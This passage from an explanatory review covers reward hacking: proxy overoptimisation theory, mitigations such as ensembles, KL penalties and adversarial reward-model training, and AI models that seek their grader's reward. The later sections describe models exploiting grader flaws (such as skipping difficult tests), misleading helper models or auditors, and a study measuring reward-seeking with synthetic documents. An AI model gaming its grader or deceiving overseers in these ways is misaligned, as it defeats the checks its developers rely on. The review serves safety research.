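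Omitting an attribute from the proxy does no harm if that attribute does not trade off against anything the proxy rewards. Engineers can test this by measuring the attribute during training, but only for attributes they have thought of. Measuring the signal-to-distortion ratio, for example, revealed such a trade-off in speech enhancers trained on PESQ.

### Very large spaces of outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy needs if a highly capable AI will optimise it. Their proxies score the outcome of the AI's actions, not the actions themselves.

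In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes are attainable. The AI knows which ones are attainable and chooses the one with the highest proxy score. The designer has to fix the proxy without this knowledge. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable. This is equivalent to sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The proxy must therefore hold information about every group. For the AI's choice to be safe at least half the time, the theorem requires at least

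10⁶ × [0.5·log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.999)] ≈ 4 million bits.

A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit of information, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. If one outcome in a billion were attainable, the minimum would be 4 billion. These probabilities are illustrative, but Marklund and colleagues think a real proxy might need to cover millions or billions of alternatives, each of which might take terabytes to describe.

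For their theorem, Marklund and colleagues also assume that a typical outcome of strong optimisation is far worse than what an uninformed policy produces. A robot with random controls falls over and does little damage, but a highly capable robot that maximises a random score may rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants. This assumption explains why the outcome in their theorem is so much worse than the plateau in the model of Aouad and colleagues, where unfamiliar answers are of average quality.

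The main weakness of the basic theorem is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, whereas real evaluators generalise. An extension therefore lets all outcomes in a group share a value. The amount of information needed then depends on how often the AI can attain at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this amount remains very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a safe group is so broad that the AI can nearly always attain something in it, the factor of a million shrinks to about one, and a few bits are enough. Nobody has measured which assumption fits real tasks better, and tests of a current system would not settle it.

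The paper also proves that a crude proxy can be useful if optimisation is weak. However small the amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than an uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. In the three-answer example, the flawed evaluator was also useful up to about λ = 30.

### Errors that are harmless or helpful

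These theorems concern final results, but errors also affect how quickly training progresses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a policy gradient in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the basic case, each output has its own *logit*, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. The logit changes at the rate

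p(y) · (r̂(y) − average proxy score).

Because of the factor p(y), a common output of middling quality can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. In one experiment, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the starting probabilities are 1%, 30% and 69%, which makes the average reward −0.44. With a perfect evaluator, the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37, and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and learning nearly stops.

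Now suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of −1. That output's logit falls, and the model moves directly toward the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that this kind of error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The same equation shows which errors have little effect. An output that scores below the current average usually doesn't gain probability, so how far below rarely matters. Errors on outputs that are very rare at the start also have little effect for a limited time, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. In the three-answer example, the good answer's logit at first grows about 19 times as fast as the poor answer's, so a policy gradient would move to the good answer first and only slowly drift toward the poor one.

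These categories are hard to use for choosing an evaluator. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models and used another reward model's scores as the true scores. They adjusted the usual accuracy test to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer scored below the language model's average. The adjusted accuracy was usually a better guide to which reward model would produce the largest true gain, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

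Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training a small model on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so a large difference in starting difficulty is a useful warning about partial credit but is not enough to decide which reward to use.

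### Curves that do not rise and then fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as best-of-n and similar methods optimize harder against an imperfect evaluator. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Let u be an output's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true quality at that rank. As n grows, best-of-n returns outputs with u closer and closer to 1, so drawing more outputs eventually helps if r(u) is rising near u = 1 and does harm if it is falling there.

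Errors can matter even if they affect only the small share of answers that the evaluator rates highest. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the evaluator wrong only about those it rated in the top few per cent. True quality eventually fell as n, the number of answers drawn, increased. If the evaluator is wrong about the top 5%, the chosen answer is one of these 40% of the time with 10 draws and 92% of the time with 50.

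Wahi calculated an example with five possible outputs in which the starting model's true quality is 0.31. When the evaluator overrates two rare outputs, true quality under best-of-n rises to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 as n increases. When the evaluator's largest error is to overrate the most common output, true quality declines from the start, so stopping early would not help.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. If r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the average true quality with n draws is

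n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

This rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and climbs to 0.92 at n = 1,000. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. In general, though, whether true quality has risen or fallen so far, an engineer cannot be sure that the trend will continue.

For best-of-n, an engineer can estimate r(u) before choosing n by labelling outputs at different ranks. Most of the labels should go to the highest ranks that best-of-n will use. With 1,000 draws, for example, 95% of the chosen outputs come from the top 0.3%. The evaluator can score a large pool with little compute, and people then need to label only a sample from the top. This way of estimating r(u) is less useful for gradient training, which can take the model far outside that pool.

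## Methods that delay or limit exploitation

Engineers can update the evaluator, make it harder to exploit, limit how much the network changes, or watch for the point where true quality starts to fall. In tests, these methods usually raise the peak in true quality or delay its decline, but they rarely eliminate exploitation. Each method also leaves a particular kind of error in place, so the best choice depends on which errors the evaluator makes.

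### Refreshing the evaluator in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much a language model should gain from a refreshed evaluator. For a single run, the gain is R = d(α − β log d), where d² is the KL divergence. Suppose an engineer splits the run into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k against a newly fitted evaluator. One round then gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k),

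and k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d) + β·d·log k.

The first term is the gain from a single run, so refreshing adds β·d·log k. With the constants used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.2), a single run to d = 15, or 225 nats, gains 0.88. Four rounds over the same distance would gain about 5.0.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold when there are many rounds, because it makes the peak gain proportional to k, so 100 rounds would give 100 times the best gain of a single run. Gao and colleagues also expect it to fail when the rounds are very short. Refreshing the evaluator leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not recover the quality lost to the evaluator's random noise.

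*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, each with three steps. It used a language model with 410 million parameters, evaluators with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion.

1. The latest language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. The researchers fit a new evaluator to the comparisons.
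3. The language model trains against this evaluator for 6,000 steps of PPO.

In the first round, the average gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

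The evaluator worked best when the researchers fitted it to the comparisons from all rounds. Part of the benefit came from more data, since the pool grew to four times its original size. But evaluators fitted only to the newest comparisons also did much better than the first evaluator, which was fitted to the same number, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

It was also safest to start each round from the original language model. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model never recovered from its early overoptimisation. Its outputs had become less varied, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier weights helped on average, but the worst runs still did badly.

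These results fit poorly with the formula, which describes a network that continues from one round to the next. However, the first round in this experiment ran well past its peak, which an engineer splitting a run into short rounds would try to avoid.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

New labels cost money in every round. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) proposed R2M, which updates the reward model without new labels. R2M uses the language model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

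1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm keeps the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model reads each answer and combines its own internal summary with information from those hidden states. The hidden states have no weight at first and gain influence as training continues.
3. The language model trains on the resulting scores.
4. For each prompt, the algorithm labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It uses these pairs to update the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. An extra loss term spreads the scores within each group further apart.

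Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, with a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.9% |
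| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen after extra training on labelled preferences | 30.5% |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

The hidden states therefore seem to carry useful information, and using them took little extra computation. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% with a frozen reward model to 81.6% with R2M.

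The main risk is in the fourth step, because the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the algorithm labels such answers as preferred, and the update can raise their scores further. This does not seem to have been a serious problem in these experiments, since the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. But that test used existing answers, not the ones that further optimisation would produce. Wang and colleagues warn that when an evaluator and a network adapt to each other, they can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

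True labels avoid this circularity, but they include the errors of the person or system that supplies them. For example, MetricGAN's evaluator learned to predict PESQ scores, including their errors.

### Smoothness

If true quality changes gradually, two nearly identical outputs should have similar scores. An evaluator that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. This is one reason to limit how sharply an evaluator's score can change between similar outputs, as was done with Quality-Net.

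Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left the evaluator unchanged and steered the network away from places where the proxy score changes sharply. Their method maximises

Ĵ(θ) − γ·‖∂Ĵ/∂θ‖²,

where ‖∂Ĵ/∂θ‖² is the squared length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's own gradient cheaply, the algorithm computes ∂Ĵ/∂θ twice, once at the current weights and once after a tiny step along the gradient, and uses the difference.

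In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems with another small model as the judge. Without the penalty, the gradient grew longer as the true score collapsed. The penalty prevented the collapse. The method also did better than a KL penalty in experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges.

The supporting proof applies to continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, so it does not cover text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown whether the penalty keeps a network out of flat regions where the evaluator is wrong. Limiting an evaluator's slope can also leave it wrong. The straight line fitted to y between 0 and 1 in an earlier example is smooth, but following it reduced true quality to zero.

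### Training the evaluator on attacks

An engineer can also search for overrated outputs before training the network and teach the evaluator to score them lower. Trabucco and colleagues did this for designs with their conservative objective models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version for language called Adv-RM.

1. Take the reward model under attack, r̂₁, and a second reward model, r̂₂.
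2. Use a policy gradient to train a language model to write answers that maximise r̂₁ − λr̂₂, where λ is between 8 and 12. The answers must still score above the starting model's average on r̂₁.
3. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. Pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

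Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that it had found a worse answer with a higher score in 100% of cases for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

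After two rounds of adversarial training, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the new evaluators kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as models trained against an ordinary evaluator. In the experiment with a gold model, the best gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the score began to fall later. A standard accuracy test would barely have shown the difference, because the evaluator's score on it rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

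The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to each other. The method cannot find answers that both reward models overrate, because it relies on disagreement between the models to identify bad answers.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of evaluators that score the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

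- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement

Suppose five evaluators give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give answer B a score of 1.5. Averaging favours A (2 against 1.5), so a single faulty evaluator decides the result. Using the lowest score favours B (1.5 against 1). The disagreement penalty also favours B. The variance of A's scores is 4, so with λ = 0.5, A scores 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while B stays at 1.5.

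Coste and colleagues fitted five evaluators to the same data, varying only the random starting values of their scoring layers and the order of their training examples. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. With the reversed labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single evaluator. Averaging the evaluators' scores still led to overoptimisation, whereas taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the evaluators did not. Under PPO, these last two methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it.

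Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about outputs selected by optimisation. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed the most.

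Ensembles were more useful when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarisation, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. Under reinforcement learning, policies trained against the more diverse ensembles also overoptimised least often.

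### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

Some exploits worked on every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. A language model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

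These evaluators had all learned from the same preferences, and in the summarisation data people's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so every evaluator could learn to associate length with quality. Different random seeds change details of what an evaluator learns, but they don't remove a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. None of the evaluators had been trained on summaries as long as those that training eventually produced, and they all extended the pattern to these longer summaries in the same way.

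Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the effect with a standard formula. If m evaluators each have an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors, the variance of their average error is

σ²·[1/m + ρ·(m − 1)/m].

With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators reduce the variance to 0.6σ², which lowers the typical error by only 23%, and no number of evaluators could reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four language-model judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

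Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors that differ between them. Suppose every evaluator overrates long answers by one point. They would give the same scores if long answers really were one point better and they had no such error. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, evaluator scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. To detect one, an engineer needs outside evidence of true quality or an additional assumption about the errors.

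More elaborate ways of combining scores do not solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab tested six of them on mathematics problems, choosing among 32 answers with up to five judges. None was reliably better than the plain average at choosing correct answers, though using five judges was slightly better than using one. The answers came from a weak model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed small differences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the average usually did as well as any other rule. Cautious rules may have helped Coste and colleagues more because their labels were noisier and their search was much larger.

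Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models that merge several specialised parts, reviews ensembles that share one network but have several scoring layers, ensembles that add a small set of weights for each member, and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that studies of added weights and weight averaging had used only models from a single pretraining run, so these ensembles lacked the diversity that had helped most. When Wolf and colleagues combined the small evaluators from successive rounds, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly improved on the latest evaluator. With larger evaluators, combining scores came close to the results from pooled data.

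### KL penalties

A KL penalty reduces the proxy score by a multiple of the KL divergence, to keep the network's outputs close to those that the evaluator can score accurately.

Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and plotted the gold score against the divergence. All the runs followed nearly the same curve, and a stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on it. Training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence would have given the same gold score, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It could prevent the gold score from declining, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

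Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the network from a recent version of itself. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

Newer experiments partly support the finding. In the study by Coste and colleagues, a single evaluator needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty noticeably reduced the final gold score. With either of the cautious ensemble rules, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the score. The penalty is clearly useful here, but the result is consistent with the ensemble improving the curve and the penalty stopping training from going too far along it.

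Ackermann and colleagues give some evidence that a penalty can do more than stop training early. They tested *reference resets*, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current one. On a summarisation task, the resets led training to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and improved the results. The choice of reference model can therefore affect where training goes. Their gradient penalty worked even better, without any KL penalty.

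Earlier evidence on KL penalties was less favourable. Shrinking an image generator's added weights worked better than a KL penalty, and a KL limit gives little protection when the quality estimate has heavy-tailed errors.

### Early stopping and pessimistic selection

Early stopping has no drawback if the engineer knows when to stop. The law derived by Aouad and colleagues suggests stopping at about log(pM) nats of divergence for M comparisons. But p, the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt, is hard to measure, and the rule is a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues had 1,000 comparisons in their first round, so the rule would allow at most about 7 nats, but the severe decline came only after about 200. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither score.

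*Pessimistic selection* ranks outputs by a deliberately low estimate, such as

r̂(y) − c·s(y),

where s(y) is the evaluator's uncertainty about output y and c sets the degree of caution. With c = 1, this rule makes the same choice as the best guess did in the earlier example of two noisy scores: 4 − 1 = 3 beats 5 − 3 = 2. Taking an ensemble's lowest score is another form of pessimism, as are TD3's twin critics and conservative objective models. All of these discourage the network from moving toward outputs that only some evaluators rate highly, or that differ too much from the data.

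An uncertainty penalty works only if the estimated uncertainty is related to the actual error. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but strongly negatively correlated with it for answers from their attack (−0.70). Penalizing every small disagreement therefore adds noise to training, while large disagreements are a useful warning. The network may also never learn to produce outputs that are good but unfamiliar, because the penalty discourages them.

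### Detecting when true quality starts to fall

The most dependable check is to collect fresh true labels for the network's current outputs. Suppose people compare its answers with those of an earlier version on 400 prompts. If the two versions are equally good, the measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a true fall from 50% to 45% is barely detectable. Detecting a fall to 49% with the same confidence would take about 10,000 comparisons. A slow decline can therefore continue for some time before anyone can be sure of it.

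Average scores can also hide problems among the outputs that the evaluator rates most highly. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. After an initial improvement, the two distributions grew further apart at high divergence in every round. Like the averages, this comparison requires a true score for every output. The length of the gradient, which rose during the collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, can be measured without labels, but it can only warn of exploitation that involves sharp changes in the score.

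A *held-out evaluator*, such as the second reward model in cross-reward evaluation, is not used in training and costs less than human evaluation. It is most informative when it differs from the training evaluator in both its data and its pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their language models with a large reward model fitted to the same preferences as the training evaluators, and with a separate language model that had not seen those preferences. The separate model revealed more exploitation under reinforcement learning, and the win rates it measured fell as the divergence grew. Evaluators that shared a pretraining run with the evaluator used for selection also overrated the selected outputs.

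Independent evaluators can disagree for other reasons. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one judge could easily score a change as an improvement and the other as a decline. A held-out judge's random error also makes the training evaluators appear to share more error than they do, because the same mistake enters every comparison with that judge. Using two held-out judges can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, but Afrin and Shihab estimated that a useful guarantee for the mathematics task would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

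### Why a held-out evaluator wears out

A held-out evaluator loses some of its value once an engineer uses it to choose between models, because the choice is then a best-of-n search with the held-out score as the proxy. If 20 saved versions of a network are equally good, and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the highest measured win rate will be about 4.7 points too high on average. Testing on more prompts reduces this random error, but if the evaluator consistently overrates long answers, the engineer will still tend to choose the version that writes the longest ones.

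A held-out evaluator can still help an engineer decide when to stop training, because choosing one of 20 versions of the model puts much less optimization pressure on the evaluator than thousands of gradient steps would. The pressure grows if the engineer also uses the evaluator to select training settings, reward weights and prompts, and it becomes much stronger if the held-out score is added to the reward. To measure the final model's quality, the engineer needs labels that were not used for any of these choices.

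### Requirements and remaining errors

| Remedy | What it requires | Which error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the evaluator | New true labels in every round | Mistakes in the labels |
| R2M | Access to the language model's hidden states | Mistakes that the reward model repeats in its own labels |
| Gradient penalty | An extra gradient calculation at each step | Broad, flat regions of overrated outputs |
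| Adversarial training | A second evaluator and about three times the compute | Errors that both evaluators share |
| Average of an ensemble | Several evaluators, preferably from different pretraining runs | Shared errors and very large errors in one member |
| Pessimistic selection | An estimate of uncertainty that is related to the error | Shared errors and underrated new outputs |
| KL penalty | The starting model and a well-chosen strength | Errors that the network can reach with a small divergence |
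| Early stopping | Repeated measurements of true quality | Errors that training has already exploited before the peak |
| Fresh true labels as a check | People or measurements throughout training | Declines too small for the sample to reveal |
| Held-out evaluator | Different data and pretraining, and no role in choosing models | Errors that it shares with the training evaluator |

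## What this means for training aligned AI systems

The speech enhancer trained against Quality-Net had no information about Quality-Net. Gradient updates to its weights moved its output toward sounds that Quality-Net overrated. This process, called *drift* here, requires no intent from the network, and it is enough to explain the rise and fall of true quality in the experiments described so far.

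Unlike a speech enhancer, a large language model could also choose an answer because it expects a high score. It has read a great deal about how developers train and test language models, so it may represent the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its *grader* and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is anything that scores the model's behaviour, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests.

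Suppose automatic tests score a coding model. Drift might give the model a habit of adding a command that skips difficult tests. The model would keep the habit even where nobody runs tests, and a grader that works differently would not reward it. A reward-seeking model would instead try to work out what the grader checks in each new task, so it could exploit a flaw that never came up in training. It would also behave well whenever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour, which makes it harder to recognise.

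### How drift spreads a trait

Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(λr̂), as in the three-answer example. Let z be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 if it does not. Then

rate of change of the average z as λ increases = covariance of z and r̂.

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a list, and those answers score 0.6 on average while the rest average 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, so raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the share of answers with lists to about 32%. Lists become more common even if the score depends only on something that usually accompanies them.

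*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small policy trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method. The reward depended only on an action's quality, yet a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

Reward-seeking can spread in the same way. If a model occasionally reasons about its grader, and the answers that follow score above average, ordinary training will make such reasoning more common and can gradually produce a reward-seeking model that nobody intended to build.

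### Agents that search for a high grade

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against designing agents whose main aim is a high rating from a grader. He considered a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds, the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the actor's only goal is the highest possible rating.

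1. The grader makes errors, so some plans get very high ratings without producing diamonds.
2. The actor cares only about the rating, so it has no reason to prefer an honest plan to one that fools the grader.
3. The actor becomes more likely to find a plan that fools the grader as it considers more plans and understands the grader better.
4. The developer therefore needs a grader that never rates a bad plan above the best good one, for any plan the actor could find.

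The last requirement is hard to meet because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

He gave the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy cares about working hard, and in the other he cares about what his mother would rate as working hard. Both boys behave well at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which unconsciously raises her rating of any plan that involves him, so the second boy learns to spend more time near the teacher and less on his work. A far more intelligent version of this boy would look for anything that produced an extreme rating, even if it had little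 to do with school. The first boy can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to search for ways to mislead his mother.

The same difficulty arises with goals as simple as planting flowers, so Turner blamed the design rather than the complexity of human values. The difficulty also doesn't require the actor to tamper with any equipment, since the grader could be a hypothetical standard, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan.

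The 2ε bound described earlier implies that such a design would be safe if the grader's error were small for every possible plan, but fitting a grader to data cannot guarantee this. If an actor deliberately looked for large errors, that would be a clear case of the adversarial Goodhart effect.

Turner also clarified that he was not objecting to using graders in training. A developer can reward a network whenever it picks up a diamond. The reward changes the network's weights, but the trained network may pursue diamonds, or something else that accompanied the reward, without pursuing the reward itself. His argument therefore applies to agents that already aim at a high grade, and does not address whether training produces such agents.

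### Replies to the argument

Critics replied in online discussions that any capable planner has to select its plans somehow. If an agent considers only three plans for a difficult task and all three are useful, whatever process suggested them has already done much of the selection, and that process can make errors too. Turner answered that an agent can decide which plans are worth thinking about and avoid the kinds most likely to mislead it. A person who compares a few plans and picks the most promising one is using a grade, but is aiming for the outcome rather than the grade.

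Some critics suggested that a grader could consider whether the actor was trying to trick it. Turner had imagined a grader made of simulated people who could think about a plan for 5,000 years. One critic said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his own judgement, and would return an error message without looking at the plan if he still felt unsure. This safeguard could work, but the grader would have to recognise its own limits extremely reliably, because the actor would still favour any plan that got past the safeguard with a higher rating than every honest plan.

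The most serious objection is that Turner's alternative could fail in a similar way. Turner wanted developers to make an agent value diamonds directly, but they would have to teach it that value, and their training signal could contain errors. A developer might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, or reward the agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The agent might later fill the world with clear quartz. From the developer's point of view, it would be exploiting the difference between what it values and what the developer meant, much as the actor exploits the grader. A grader also has the advantage that its ratings can be changed later if the developer learns that sapphires are better than diamonds.

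Turner answered that values need not be perfect. A person can love someone for a lifetime without having an exactly correct definition of love, and an agent that values diamonds has a reason to avoid fooling itself about them. This is plausible for small errors, but an agent that values quartz instead would pursue quartz just as carefully. The exchange rests on thought experiments and doesn't establish which design would leave smaller errors in practice. It does support the narrower conclusion that an agent that searches widely for the highest grade needs a much more reliable grader than an agent that uses grades to compare a few ordinary plans.

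### Alignment methods that rely on helper models

Many proposals for aligning AI use one model to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the first model the helper and the second the main system. It rates five kinds of proposal on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

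| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

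These ratings are subjective. The incentive is high in the first two rows because the main system is trained on the helper's score, so training rewards it for exploiting flaws in that score. New human feedback during training can correct the helper, but the main system may find new flaws faster than people can label them, or learn to mislead the people too.

Imitation is less risky because the model is trained only to match a set of demonstrations. The nearest equivalent to exploitation is overfitting to them, which is relatively harmless. However, imitation limits performance to around human level.

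Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to extend a model that learned by imitation to harder questions. The model answers them by giving simpler questions to copies of itself, and a new model is trained on the results. The original model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. But it may also be good at predicting which questions those are, and one misleading answer could spread through the whole chain of questions.

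Auditing tools inspect the main system without training it, so it has less opportunity to learn their flaws by trial and error. Engineers still create some pressure to exploit those flaws if they use a tool's results to stop a training run or change its settings, as with the held-out evaluators described earlier. A system that had long-term aims and knew about the audit might also try to deceive the tool.

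The analysis covers both drift and reward-seeking, and the "adversary" in it may be only a simple optimisation process such as gradient descent. The high rating in the first row has strong support because exploitation of learned reward models is well documented, including in the experiments that measured overoptimisation curves. The other ratings depend more on argument.

FAR.AI also doubted that greater ability would make helpers secure. Its researchers had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This was a demanding test because Go programs are built to withstand opponents. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards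 and a 35% chance that they never would. It therefore favoured developing alignment methods that still work when a helper has exploitable flaws.

### Measuring reward-seeking

As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that follows its developer's intentions behaves identically to one that follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, where a "belief" means information that affects what the model does.

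1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
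3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each copy used a given style.

Suppose the style is double quotation marks. If the model uses them 80% of the time when the grader supposedly prefers them and the users don't, but 20% of the time when the preferences are swapped, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would show a gap in the users' favour. The method needs two opposed authorities because the model may otherwise assume they agree. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

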